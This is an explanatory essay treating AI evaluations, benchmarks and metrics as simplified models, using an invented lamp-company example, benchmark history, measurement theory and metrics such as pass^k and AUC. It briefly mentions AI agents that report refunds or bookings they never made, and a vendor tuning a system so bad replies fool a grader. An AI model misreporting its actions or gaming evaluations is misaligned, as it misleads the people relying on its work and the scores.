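# Metrics, datasets and evaluations as simplified models: what a score leaves out and how to read it

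## How an evaluation turns behaviour into a number

An evaluation of an AI system is a test in which someone gives the system a set of tasks, applies a rule to its responses, and reports the result, usually as a number. Developers publish these numbers in their announcements, and buyers, officials and journalists use them to compare systems they may never have tried. At every step between a system's behaviour and its score, the evaluator keeps some information about that behaviour and leaves out the rest.

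From here on, "model" means a simplified representation of something, built for a purpose, such as a map or a set of equations for the tides. An evaluation is a model in this sense, and the AI program or product it tests is the "system". Most other sciences use "model" this way, but in machine learning the word usually means the trained program itself, as in "language model". The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses both senses. In one chapter a model is a program that sorts handwritten characters, and in another it is a set of assumptions about what causes heart disease, which may or may not fit the real world.

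### One evaluation from start to finish

In this invented example, a mail-order lamp company receives about 3,000 customer letters a week. Three vendors offer AI systems that could answer them, and the manager of the correspondence department wants to know whether any is good enough.

She first chooses a target, which is what she wants to learn from the evaluation. She picks how often a system sends a reply that her own staff would have been content to send. The company also cares about the cost of each reply and whether the customer orders again, among other things. She leaves those out because her staff can judge a reply today, while repeat orders would take a year to observe. Many evaluators skip this step. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in research, product and policy work about the tests they use. When they found a test unsatisfactory,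 they complained that its goals were poorly defined and remote from real use.

The manager next turns the target into a task that a program can attempt. The system will receive one letter and the customer's order record. It must return one reply and, where the company owes a refund, an entry in the refund ledger. In real correspondence, customers also write back, enclose photographs, lose patience and telephone, and the task leaves all of this out. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, distinguish a task defined in words from a task defined by a collection of inputs and correct outputs, and they observe that machine learning relies heavily on the collection. The systems will be tested on the letters the manager happens to gather, whatever she wrote in her description.

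She gathers 200 letters from the March archive. Each item in the dataset consists of a letter, its order record and a clerk's notes on what a correct reply must contain. Of the 200 letters, 120 concern deliveries, 60 concern refunds, and 20 concern lamps that arrived damaged or overheated in use. She includes some refund requests that the company ought to refuse, since otherwise a system that refunded everybody would do very well. She leaves out letters in languages other than English and a dozen letters on which two senior clerks could not agree about the right reply.

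That last decision follows standard advice. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for software teams, recommends items on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, because ambiguous items add noise to the score. The advice is sound, but following it removed every letter that experienced clerks disagreed about, and those letters are probably the hardest part of the job. The dataset also contains nothing from the Christmas rush.

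To run the systems, she next needs a harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and limits within which a system works during a test. She writes the instructions that every system will receive, connects each system to a copy of the order database, allows ten steps per letter, and gives each system one attempt at each item. Anthropic distinguishes an evaluation harness, which hands out the items, records what happens and adds up the grades, from an agent harness, which lets the trained program call tools and take actions. Testing an agent, a system that acts over many steps, means testing the program and its agent harness together. The score therefore describes the combination, and a different prompt or a limit of twenty steps could change the score. A single attempt also hides variation between runs, since a system might answer a letter properly on Monday and fail on the same letter on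 Tuesday.

Somebody must then grade the replies. Evaluators have three kinds of grader to choose from:

- Fixed code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it tends to reject valid answers in an unexpected form.
- A second AI system with a written marking guide copes better with free text, though its verdicts vary and it needs checking against human judgement.
- Human experts supply the standard for the other two, slowly and at some expense.

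The manager uses code to compare the refund ledger with the clerk's notes, and an AI grader to judge the text of the reply. An item passes only if it passes both checks. Checking the ledger matters because a system can write that it has sent a refund when it hasn't. The guide's example is a booking agent that reports a reservation when the airline's database holds none.

Grading discards two kinds of information. A pass-or-fail grade doesn't distinguish among failures, so a reply in a slightly stiff tone and a $400 refund to the wrong customer both score zero. A grader also credits only what its author foresaw. Anthropic's engineers describe a simulated airline test in which Claude Opus 4.5, one of the company's systems, found a loophole in the booking policy and got the customer a better result than the expected solution, but was marked as failing. They also cite an audit of Terminal-Bench,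 a set of technical computing tasks, which identified the risk that instructions ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the grading code looks in one particular place. A capable system can then fail through no fault of its own.

The manager now has 200 grades for each system, 600 in all, which is too many for a director to read. She therefore calculates the share of items that each system passed. This step is an aggregation, which combines many results into fewer. The metric is her whole rule for turning replies into a percentage, including the two checks and the equal weight given to every letter.

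| Kind of letter | Items | System A passed | System B passed | System C passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 120 | 114 | 104 | 96 |
| Refunds | 60 | 50 | 46 | 42 |
| Damaged or overheating lamps | 20 | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| All letters | 200 | 172 (86%) | 166 (83%) | 150 (75%) |

The directors will see the bottom row, which doesn't show that System A failed twelve of the twenty letters about damaged or overheating lamps while System B failed four. A company that worries about house fires might regard this as the most important fact in the table.

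Last, she ranks the systems A, B, C. A leaderboard is a table, usually public, that ranks systems by score. A ranking does not show the size of the gaps between scores. System A leads B by six letters and B leads C by sixteen, but each gap becomes one place. The ranking also leaves out price and speed, because the manager set those aside when she chose her target.

So far this test is private. If the company published its letters, metric and harness settings, and other firms began to test their own systems on them, the test would become a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed combination of dataset, metric and running conditions that people use to compare systems. The word comes from surveying. According to the essay *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking*, surveyors cut horizontal marks into stone so that an angle-iron placed there could form a "bench" for a levelling rod. Under Raji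 and colleagues' definition, a dataset and a metric become a benchmark when a community of researchers adopts them as a shared framework for comparison. Researchers might well adopt a lamp company's letters because they were available, even if another collection deserved the attention more.

### Where the shared test set came from

In March 1959, Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Telephone Laboratories presented work on character recognition at a computer conference in San Francisco (Nagy, 2010, in *Document Systems Analysis*). They had scanned 26 letters and 10 digits in the handwriting of 50 people, 1,800 characters in all, and stored them on punch cards. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, they reported that they could not reproduce the results of another researcher, Woody Bledsoe, who then asked for the data and received the cards by post. Bledsoe trained his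 program on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other 10, so that it could not succeed by memorising the characters it was trained on. This may have been the first split into training and test data. His error rate was about 60%. Chao Kong Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, used the same split and got 41.7%, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute later reduced the error to 31.7%. People who tried to read the characters got 15.7% of them wrong.

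Those figures are poor, but anyone could compare them, which was new. In *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, a history of the field's early decades, Mendon-Plasek (2020) describes the inability to compare recognition systems as one of two crises that researchers faced by the 1960s, since each laboratory had its own methods, devices and data. Shared data offered a solution, but few researchers used it at the time. Fewer than twenty copies of Highleyman's cards may ever have been distributed.

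The idea returned in the 1980s with government funding. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had grown wary of AI projects that delivered less than their developers had promised. Its programme manager Charles Wayne required progress in speech recognition to be measured on shared tests, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, curated the data. One result was TIMIT, a collection of ten spoken sentences from each of 630 people, which first circulated on a CD-ROM in 1988. Researchers came to call this arrangement the Common Task Framework. Raji and colleagues list its parts as public training data, competitors who all attempt the same task, and a referee who scores their entries. Public rankings developed around it. By 1999 Yann LeCun, one of the creators of the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, kept a list on his website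 of the error rates that different methods had achieved, from 12% down to 0.7%. The film-rental company Netflix went further and ran a contest with a million-dollar prize from 2006 to 2009. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021), in *fairness and machine learning*, describe how Netflix kept about three million film ratings secret, used half of them for a running leaderboard, and saved the other half to decide the winner. Netflix held back the second half in case contestants had repeatedly adjusted their programs to fit the first.

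### Who acts on the number

Shared tests began as a convenience for researchers and funders. Now a new method largely has to beat the best previous score on a relevant benchmark before other researchers will accept it, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). Scores also have a growing audience outside research, including the press. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that chief executives recite their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, in presentations to shareholders. John Pavlus, in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), calls benchmarks the rulers of AI "in both senses of the word", because researchers measure with them and the whole field adapts to them.

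Buyers have relied on such tests for longer than AI researchers have. By 1976 the US government was running standard programs on competing computers before deciding which to buy. NIST still lists procurers, along with developers and evaluators, among the intended users of its work on AI benchmark statistics. Regulators are a more recent audience. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, regulators and other policymakers increasingly emphasise independent testing of advanced systems before deployment, and NIST has started a programme in which the systems can't access the test data beforehand.

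The academics whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed generally thought public benchmarks were a suitable measure of research progress. People in product and policy work often found them inadequate for substantive decisions, and some built their own tests. A low score could stop a deployment, but a high score did not guarantee one. The sample was small and entirely based in the United States, but this asymmetry makes sense, because a system that fails on easy letters will probably fail on hard ones too, while a system that succeeds on easy letters may still fail on hard ones.

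Official guidance on evaluations is still at an early stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice that accompanied draft guidance in early 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document for evaluators from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

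The lamp company's manager now has to interpret her score, which for any test means deciding which conclusions it supports. She knows that System A passed 172 of 200 March letters, in her harness and under her metric. She would like to conclude that the system would pass about 86% of next December's letters, or that it is a better choice than System B. The vendor would like her to conclude that it understands customers. Her directors want to know whether it can send replies that no clerk has read. These conclusions all go beyond the 200 grades, some further than others, and they need different evidence.

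## In what sense an evaluation is a model

The lamp company's manager has 200 grades and wants to draw a conclusion about future letters. Naval engineers face a similar problem when they use a small copy of a ship to predict the water resistance of the full-sized one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* explains that they can't just multiply the resistance of a 1:100 copy by a hundred, because the two resistances are related in a complicated way that takes thorough study to establish. Once the engineers know that relation, they can use the copy to predict the ship's resistance. The manager likewise needs to know how her grades relate to the company's real correspondence.

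### The parts of a model

A scientific model represents a selected part of the world, which philosophers call its target. People build or choose a model for a purpose, and simplify its target in two ways. Abstraction leaves features out. A model of the solar system that gives each planet's position over time, but not its geology, is incomplete, though what it does give may be true. Idealisation deliberately adds something false, as when a physicist treats the ice on a rink, which has a little friction, as frictionless. Sanchez Dorado's *Abstraction as Strategy* describes an abstract model as an incomplete image of its target and an idealised model as a partly false one. Many models are both abstract and idealised. For example, a model that leaves out the planets' geology may also treat them as perfect spheres.

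With an abstraction, it is often enough to draw no conclusions about what the model omits, but with an idealisation the user needs either a reason to think the falsehood is too small to matter or a way to correct for it.

The target of the manager's metric is the quality of a reply, as her staff would judge it, and its purpose is to help her compare three vendors. It omits how long each reply took. It also idealises, because it gives every failure the same weight, although nobody at the company believes that all failures are equally bad. Here an omission can become a distortion. A fail mark on one reply merely omits how bad the failure was, but when the manager compares the vendors' total marks, she assumes that severity makes no difference to the comparison, which may be false. Some philosophers, including Nancy Cartwright, accept that an abstraction can be false in this way, by neglecting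 a factor that has an effect.

The dataset's target is the company's correspondence, and its purpose is to give each vendor the same representative work. It leaves out the Christmas rush and all letters not written in English. Its idealisations are harder to see. Each item carries a clerk's notes, in which one verdict is treated as settled. If the manager included a higher share of unjustified refund requests than the company actually receives, the proportions are false too, though she had a good reason.

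The test procedure models the system at work in the department, and its purpose is to put all three systems under equal conditions. It leaves out customers who write back. It also runs each system on a private copy of the order database, which doesn't change while the system reads it, whereas clerks and warehouse staff change the real one all day. The manager could remove this idealisation later with a supervised trial on live orders. Philosophers sometimes reserve the name "Galilean" for idealisations that a modeller can remove step by step. Others are harder to remove, such as the pretence that the same letter arrives three times, once for each vendor. Without that pretence, the manager would lose her comparison.

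The statistician George Box is known for the sentence "All models are wrong, but some are useful." SAS's *Did George Box say, "All models are wrong, but some are useful"?* (2025) traces the first half to 1976 and finds the whole sentence in a 1987 textbook that Box wrote with Norman Draper. There they use a polynomial, a sum of powers of a variable, to approximate a true curve, and point out that an approximation can be useful because all models are approximations. This example suggests a stricter reading of the sentence, which could otherwise excuse any model. A polynomial that follows a curve closely over one range may be badly wrong outside it.

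To call a model useful, one has to say what it is useful for. *Data Models, Representation, and Adequacy-for-Purpose* (Bokulich and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a rain gauge that holds 35 mm of water. The meteorologist knows that the figure is too low, because wind carries some rain past the gauge, but she can still use it to tell whether more than 10 mm fell. A year of such readings might give the annual rainfall to within 10% but not to within 5%. If she also had wind speeds and a reliable equation for the loss, the same readings might be enough to get within 5%. Whether the data are good enough therefore depends on the question, the method and what else the user has available.

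### From an indication to an outcome

Philosophers who study measurement have come to think that even a simple reading depends on a model. Tal (2013), in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement*, sets out the distinction behind this view, between indications and outcomes. An indication is the final state of an instrument, such as the position of a pointer or the marks on a multiple-choice paper. An outcome is a claim about the thing measured, with some uncertainty, such as that an object has a mass of 20 grams, give or take one. Getting from the indication to the outcome requires a calibration function, which relates the possible values of the quantity, the possible indications and any outside influences. Finding that function requires simplifying assumptions about the instrument, the object and their surroundings.

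Suppose the liquid in a thermometer on a garden wall stands 62 mm above its level in melting ice. That length is the indication. The maker found that the column rises 2 mm for each degree, so the bulb is at 31°C. In the shade, the air is probably at about 31°C too, but in direct sun the bulb is warmer than the air, and the observer has to subtract something, perhaps four degrees. Two people can read the same 62 mm and report air temperatures of 31°C and 27°C because they have made different assumptions about the sun.

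The maker's figure of 2 mm per degree also assumes that the liquid expands evenly. Fluids expand at different rates that are not proportional to one another, so thermometers filled with different fluids can agree at freezing and boiling but disagree in between. The physicist Ernst Mach concluded that there is no fact about which fluid expands most evenly until people choose one as the standard. Tal thinks Mach concluded this too quickly, because nineteenth-century scientists chose air based on detailed experiments in which some fluids gave more reproducible results than others.

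In the lamp company's test, the indication is that System A passed 172 of 200 letters, or 86%. The outcome the manager wants is the share of replies that her staff would have been content to send. Her main instrument is the grader, and graders make mistakes. Write *t* for the share of replies that are really good, *m* for the share of good replies that the grader wrongly fails, and *f* for the share of bad replies that it wrongly passes. Then

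pass rate = *t*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *t*)*f*

and, solving for *t*,

*t* = (pass rate − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

Suppose the clerks recheck a batch of graded replies and find that the grader is strict, failing 10% of good replies and passing 5% of bad ones. An 86% pass rate then corresponds to about 95% good replies. If they instead find that the grader is lenient, failing 2% of good replies and passing 30% of bad ones, the same pass rate corresponds to about 82% good replies. The indication is 172 in both cases, but the outcomes differ by about thirteen points.

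The pass rate also needs an uncertainty estimate. If the manager had picked her letters at random from all those the company will ever receive, the pass rate would fall within about 2.5 percentage points of its long-run value roughly two times in three. But she picked them from March, so this estimate doesn't account for any difference between March and December.

Psychologists have long used models to turn raw scores into outcomes. One of the simplest, the Rasch model of 1960, relates the probability *p* of a correct answer to the ability θ of the person and the difficulty *b* of the item:

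ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = θ − *b*.

Someone who gets 75% of items right at difficulty 0 has an ability of about 1.1 on this scale. At difficulty 1, the same person should get about 52% right. So two equal raw scores can reflect different abilities if one test was harder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, a close fit between the answers and such a model still doesn't show what the test measures. Construct validity needs separate evidence.

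### What the numbers preserve

According to the representational theory of measurement, measuring means assigning numbers to objects so that chosen relations among the objects carry over to relations among the numbers. Mathematicians call such an assignment a homomorphism. Numbers have many other relations to one another, and some of these may not correspond to anything in the world. The match is very good for the lengths of rigid rods. A longer rod gets a larger number, and the number for two rods laid end to end is the sum of their separate numbers. The match is only partial for Celsius temperatures. An object at 60°C is not twice as hot as one at 30°C, even though 60 is twice 30, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

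In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales by how much of the numbers' structure also holds for the objects measured. He identified each type by how one can replace its numbers with others without losing information about the objects.

| Scale | What the numbers preserve | Harmless relabelling | Standard example | Example from a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Same class or different class | Any one-to-one swap | Male and female | Kind of letter, coded 1, 2 or 3 |
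| Ordinal | Order | Any change that keeps the order | Mohs scale of mineral hardness | A clerk's grade for a reply |
| Interval | Order and the relative size of gaps | Multiply by a positive number, add a constant | Celsius temperature | Ability in the Rasch model, if the model holds |
| Ratio | All of these, and ratios | Multiply by a positive number | Length in metres | Seconds taken per reply |

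Stevens later put counts in a separate class, the absolute scale, which permits no relabelling. As a count of letters, 172 is on that scale. But the directors care about how good System A is at correspondence, and as a measure of that the count may be only ordinal, because one more letter passed need not always mean the same gain in ability.

An average on an ordinal scale depends on which numbers are assigned to the grades. Suppose a clerk at a company grades ten replies from each of two systems as unusable, in need of editing, acceptable or excellent. All ten of System A's replies are acceptable. Six of System B's are excellent and four need editing. To average the grades, the company has to choose a number for each, and any four increasing numbers preserve the order equally well.

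| Numbers for the four grades | System A's average | System B's average | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 3.2 | System B |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4.0 | 3.8 | System A |

The clerk's grade for each reply stays the same. The averages reverse because the second set of numbers puts a larger gap between "in need of editing" and "acceptable". We can't tell from the grades which gap is right.

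Some summaries stay the same whatever numbers the company assigns to the grades. System A has ten replies that are at least acceptable to System B's six, but System B has six excellent replies and System A has none. The manager still has to decide which of these differences matters more. If nobody will check the replies before they are sent, it is probably the first. She could also replace the grades with a measure that has equal intervals, such as the minutes a clerk needs to correct each reply. Minutes can be meaningfully averaged because a minute is the same length at either end of the scale.

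Researchers dispute whether mental abilities have real intervals. Joel Michell, a critic of psychological measurement, argues that psychologists have assumed they do without seriously testing it. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh reply that models like Rasch's do provide a test, since people's answers may not fit the model. If they are right, a benchmark's makers can justify an interval scale, but they have to test for one first, and calculating the percentage of items passed is not such a test.

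### Objections

The 200 letters can serve as a model even though they are real letters from real customers. Biologists use real mice and fruit flies as models to study processes in humans, and they have to ask how far their findings carry over. The March letters stand in for December's in much the same way. A statistician might call the letters a sample instead, and say that sampling theory already covers the step from some letters to the rest. Random selection would make that step far safer, because only chance would then separate the sample from the rest. But treating the letters as a random draw from the post is still a simplifying assumption about where they came from, and in the manager's case it is false.

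Bokulich and Parker go further and argue that all data are representations, because people produce them by interacting with the world through instruments and procedures that affect the result. Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher of science, denies that data in general are representations, but she accepts that they can be once researchers have processed them into a "data model". A benchmark dataset probably qualifies as a representation even on her view, because its makers have selected the items, cleaned them and attached answers.

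Another way to close the gap between a score and its target is operationalism, which defines the target by the procedure used to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman wrote in 1927 that "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". On this view, length is what one gets by laying rods end to end, and reasoning is whatever a reasoning benchmark measures. The view is tempting in AI, where people often use words like "understanding" without saying what would count as evidence of it.

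Taken strictly, though, the view has odd consequences. Length measured with rulers and length measured by timing light pulses become two separate quantities. Two reasoning benchmarks measure two separate abilities, so they can never contradict each other. A test also cannot be wrong. If the manager discovers that the clerk's notes on six letters give the wrong refund, she will correct them and say that the old scores contained errors, but a strict operationalist has to say that the corrected test measures a different ability. Bridgman himself conceded that two procedures may share a name for practical purposes, as long as their results agree within experimental error.

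The history of temperature measurement suggests a better account of how a concept relates to its test. People began with a rough sense of hot and cold and crude ways to rank objects by it. They then used better instruments to correct the original concept, and the sharper concept let them test the instruments more strictly. The historian and philosopher Hasok Chang calls each round an epistemic iteration. Benchmarks might improve in the same way, but Tal doubts that well-being questionnaires can, since ethical judgements affect what they ought to measure. The manager's target has the same difficulty. Which replies the company should be content to send depends partly on how it wants to treat its customers, and agreement among several tests wouldn't settle that.

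Many engineers would object that a benchmark is a tool and only has to work. Warden defends a similar view in *All AI Benchmarks are Wrong, but some are Useful*, drawing on his experience at Google. His example is BLEU, a metric that scores a translation by comparing its words with those of one or more reference translations. A translation that says "in the fall" loses marks if the reference says "in the autumn". Warden thinks BLEU is a poor way to compare different translation systems, but he defends it for developers adjusting a single system, because they need a quick automatic number to work towards and changes in BLEU at least tend to go with changes in quality.

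This is a good defence of BLEU, but it depends on knowing what BLEU leaves out. BLEU can serve one developer because two versions of the same system are likely to have similar habits of wording, so the metric's blindness to synonyms affects both about equally. Between two different systems that assumption is much weaker. (The explanation is an inference from Warden's example, but it would account for the pattern he reports.)

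Warden also describes two products that translated signs and menus through a phone's camera. Google Translate scored higher on test datasets, but users preferred Word Lens. Google Translate took a second or two to translate a still picture, while Word Lens translated several frames a second, so people could move the phone around until a good translation appeared. The scores may have been accurate for the still pictures in the test datasets, but the product managers were surprised because they had taken them as a guide to which product users would prefer. An evaluation needs to be accurate enough only in the respects its user relies on.

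*A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) uses a case from microbiome research to argue that judging data by purpose can fail when one group produces the data and another uses them. Public benchmarks are usually in this position. Their makers can't foresee every buyer's question, and a buyer may not know what was removed from the data. This makes it harder to judge whether a benchmark suits a given purpose, but its quality still depends on the purpose. The makers therefore have a reason to record what they left out and what they changed.

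### Where the analogy fails

AI developers respond to benchmarks. They see the scores, often know the items or similar ones, and gain customers by doing well. The weather, by contrast, doesn't change in response to gauges or forecasts, so a meteorologist who has worked out how much rain the wind carries past her gauge can keep using that correction.

Suppose 80% of a vendor's replies are good and the manager's grader is the strict one, which fails 10% of good replies and passes 5% of bad ones. The vendor scores 73%. It then adjusts its system until the bad replies have the confident tone and tidy layout that the grader tends to pass, and the grader now passes half of them. The score rises to 82%, although the share of good replies is still 80%. If the manager applies her old correction to the new score, she will conclude that about 91% of the replies are good. The correction no longer holds,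 even though her letters and her grader haven't changed, and she won't discover this unless the clerks read another batch.

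## What a metric and an average discard

A score can mislead even when no vendor has adjusted its system to suit the grader. Suppose the lamp company's grader never makes a mistake. System A passed 172 of 200 letters, a score of 86%, but about 10³⁴ different combinations of passes and failures would give the same score. In some, the system fails every letter about an overheating lamp, and in others it fails none.

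Nobody can work back from the 86% to the 200 grades. Often this does no harm, and statisticians have an exact condition for when it does none, which Ronald Fisher introduced in the 1920s. A summary *T* is sufficient for an unknown quantity θ if, for anyone who already knows *T*, the remaining details of the data have the same probabilities whatever θ is:

P(data | *T*, θ) = P(data | *T*).

Suppose a coin with an unknown chance *p* of landing heads comes up heads twice in three tosses. The heads could have come in three orders, HHT, HTH and THH, each with probability *p*²(1 − *p*). Given two heads, each order therefore has probability one third, whatever *p* is. The order carries no information about *p*, so someone who only wants to know *p* can ignore it. But someone who suspects that the tosser swapped coins before the last toss needs the order, because HHT and THH are different evidence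 about a swap. Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the question and on the assumptions about how the data arose.

The statistician Francis Anscombe published the best-known illustration in 1973, using four made-up datasets of eleven points each. In all four, the average of *x* is 9, the average of *y* is about 7.5, the correlation is about 0.82, and the best-fitting line is about *y* = 3 + 0.5*x*. But they look very different on a graph. The first is a cloud of points around the line, and the second is a smooth arch. In the third, ten points lie on a shallower line and one sits far above it. In the fourth, ten points share the same *x*, and the eleventh determines the slope by itself.

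If you already know that the points scatter evenly around a straight line with normally distributed errors, a few such figures contain all the information in the data about that line. But you can't tell from Anscombe's figures whether there is a line at all, and an average score has the same limitation.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose two systems each attempt 100 items, and each succeeds on 60% of attempts. The steady system always solves the same 60 items and never solves the other 40. The erratic system has a 60% chance of solving any item on each attempt. If each system gets four attempts per item, their results differ greatly.

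| Expected share of items | Steady system | Erratic system |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on a single attempt (pass@1) | 60% | 60% |
| Solved at least once in four attempts (pass@4) | 60% | 97% |
| Solved in all four attempts (pass^4) | 60% | 13% |

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws the same contrast, also at 60%, and judges the steady system far more manageable. Its users can learn which tasks not to give it. But the erratic system is better when users can easily recognise a right answer, because they can keep asking until they get one. Programmers can often do this by running tests, and pass@k became a standard metric for code. A company that sends replies to customers gets no second attempt. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, introduced pass^k for such tasks.

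If ρ is a system's chance of success on an item, pass@k is one minus the average of (1 − ρ)^k over the items, and pass^k is the average of ρ^k. For two attempts, the second formula splits neatly:

pass^2 = (average of ρ)² + variance of ρ.

The average of ρ is pass@1. Its variance measures how much the items differ in difficulty for this system, and pass@1 leaves that out. The erratic system has zero variance and a pass^2 of 36%, while the steady system has a variance of 0.24, the maximum at this success rate, and a pass^2 of 60%. The total number of successes is sufficient only if the evaluator knows that all items are equally hard for the system. Otherwise she needs the number of successes for each item.

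To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs each item *n* times, counts the successes *c*, and calculates the share of possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes. *τ-bench* gives this as C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If a system succeeds in five of six runs, there are 15 ways to choose four runs and 5 of them leave out the failed run, so the item's estimated pass^4 is one third. Its estimated pass@4 is 100%, because any four runs must include a success.

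Real systems fall somewhere between steady and erratic. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a paper on generating practice tasks for AI agents, reports one system's results on the retail tasks of τ²-Bench, the successor to *τ-bench*. The system succeeded 81.6% of the time on one attempt, and its pass^4 was 56.1%. With the same success rate, pass^4 would have been about 44% for a fully erratic system and 81.6% for a fully steady one. So some tasks were reliably easier for this system than others, but it was closer to erratic than to steady.

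An evaluator who runs each item once can't tell the steady system from the erratic one, because both would get about 60 passes and 40 failures. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes the many papers on agents that report only pass@1, too often from a single run.

Pass@k describes repeated attempts by a system as it is now. Developers use the gap between pass@1 and pass@k to decide where more training might help, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what the system will achieve after training. A high pass@k therefore doesn't show that a system which sometimes finds the answer could be trained to find it every time.

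### Errors that differ in cost

Pass rate and accuracy, the share of cases a system gets right, both count every error equally. Suppose a hospital tries two systems for screening 1,000 patients, 50 of whom are ill. One system calls everybody healthy. The other finds 45 of the ill patients but also raises 95 false alarms.

| | Ill patients found | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
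| Calls everybody healthy | 0 | 50 | 0 | 95% |
| Screens | 45 | 5 | 95 | 90% |

The useless system has the higher accuracy. To compare the two properly, the hospital needs to know what each kind of error costs. If missing an ill patient costs *M* and a false alarm costs *F*, calling everybody healthy costs 50*M* and screening costs 5*M* + 95*F*. Screening is better when 45*M* is more than 95*F*, that is, when a missed patient costs more than about 2.1 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm leads to a $100 follow-up test and a missed illness to $5,000 of extra treatment, screening costs $34,500 and calling everybody healthy costs $250,000. Ranking the systems by accuracy assumes that *M* equals *F*, which few hospitals would accept.

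The answer also depends on how common the illness is. The screening system catches 90% of ill patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. If the hospital uses it on the general public, where perhaps 5 people in 1,000 are ill, then for every 1,000 people screened it will find between four and five ill people and raise about 100 false alarms. Screening is then worthwhile only if missing a patient is at least about 22 times as bad as raising a false alarm. The same system could be worth using in a specialist clinic but not in a national programme.

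Other common metrics leave out different things. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are ill, here 45 of 140, or 32%, and it does not count the ill patients the system missed. Recall is the share of ill patients the system flags, here 90%, and it does not count false alarms. The F1 score, here 47%, combines precision and recall. It counts missed patients and false alarms equally, but leaves out the 855 healthy people the system correctly cleared.

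Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, examined 200 papers from leading conferences on language processing and computer vision. Most of the common metrics were fairly insensitive to the type of error, and the papers typically included no error analysis or examples of the systems' output. This is less of a fault in a paper that compares two learning methods with no particular use in mind, because nobody can decide how much each error matters without knowing whom it will harm. But a hospital that uses the same metric also weights all errors equally, probably without noticing.

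Many diagnostic systems give each patient a number and let the hospital set the trade-off by choosing the threshold above which it will act. A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of ill patients flagged against the share of healthy patients flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher number than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Evaluators like the AUC because it doesn't require a threshold or depend on how common the illness is.

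AUC still discards what a hospital may most need to know. Suppose a cautious system ranks 570 of the 950 healthy patients below every ill patient, and mixes the other 380 at random among the ill. A selective system ranks 30 of the 50 ill patients above every healthy patient, and mixes the other 20 at random among the healthy. Both have an AUC of 0.8. The hospital can find all 50 ill patients with the cautious system if it accepts 380 false alarms, or find 30 with the selective system and raise none. The cautious system is better only if missing an ill patient is worse than raising 19 false alarms.

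In 2009 the statistician David Hand made a more fundamental objection. He assumed that each user chooses the best threshold for how serious they consider a missed patient relative to a false alarm. The AUC then represents an average over possible levels of seriousness, with weights that depend on the scores the system produces. Comparing two systems by AUC in effect means assuming that missed patients are probably very serious for one system and probably aren't for the other, although their seriousness depends on the hospital and not on the system it is trying. Hand compared this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, and then comparing the numbers. He proposed an alternative, the H measure, which uses the same weights for every system.

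Peter Flach, José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri replied in 2011 that the trouble comes from Hand's assumption about thresholds. If a user is instead equally likely to set the threshold at any patient's number, and all cost ratios are equally likely, the expected loss is a straight-line function of the AUC, with the same weights for every system. They recommended the area under what they called a cost curve for users who do choose the best threshold.

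Both derivations are sound, so the dispute is about which assumption fits the user. Hand's seems the better fit for a hospital that will tune its threshold carefully, since few people would deliberately set a threshold at random. But a hospital that knows its costs doesn't need to average over costs it will never face. It can calculate the loss at its own ratio, as in the screening example, which requires the whole curve.

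### Errors of equal size

Errors of the same kind and size can have unequal consequences. Weather forecasters often score a wind forecast by its squared error, so an error of one metre per second gets the same penalty at any wind speed. But the effect of that error on a wind turbine's predicted output depends on the wind speed. The simplified but typical turbine in this table starts at 3.5 metres per second. Its output then grows with the cube of the wind speed until it reaches full power at 12, and it shuts down at 25 to prevent damage.

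| Forecast wind (m/s) | Actual wind (m/s) | Squared error | Expected output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4% | 0% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 58% | 42% |
| 16 | 15 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 24.5 | 25.5 | 1 | 100% | 0% |

An error of one metre per second in a wind forecast makes no difference at 16 metres per second, but near 25 it leaves the grid operator without a whole turbine's output, which somebody has to replace at short notice. A forecaster could improve her average squared error by predicting moderately strong winds better, yet be no more useful to the operator.

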